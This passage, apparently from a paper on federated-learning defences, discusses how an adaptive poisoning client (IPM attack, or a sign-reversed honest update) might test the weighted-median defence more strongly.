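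This is the only one of the three defences tested against an attacker that adapted to it. The IPM attacker re-tuned its strength and gained almost nothing, but strength was all it could change. A stronger test would also let the attacker choose the direction. For example, a client could train honestly and send its update with the sign reversed. If the server's scaling step only rescales, and the compressor treats positive and negative values alike, all five numbers would stay the same and the weighted median would be the only protection left.
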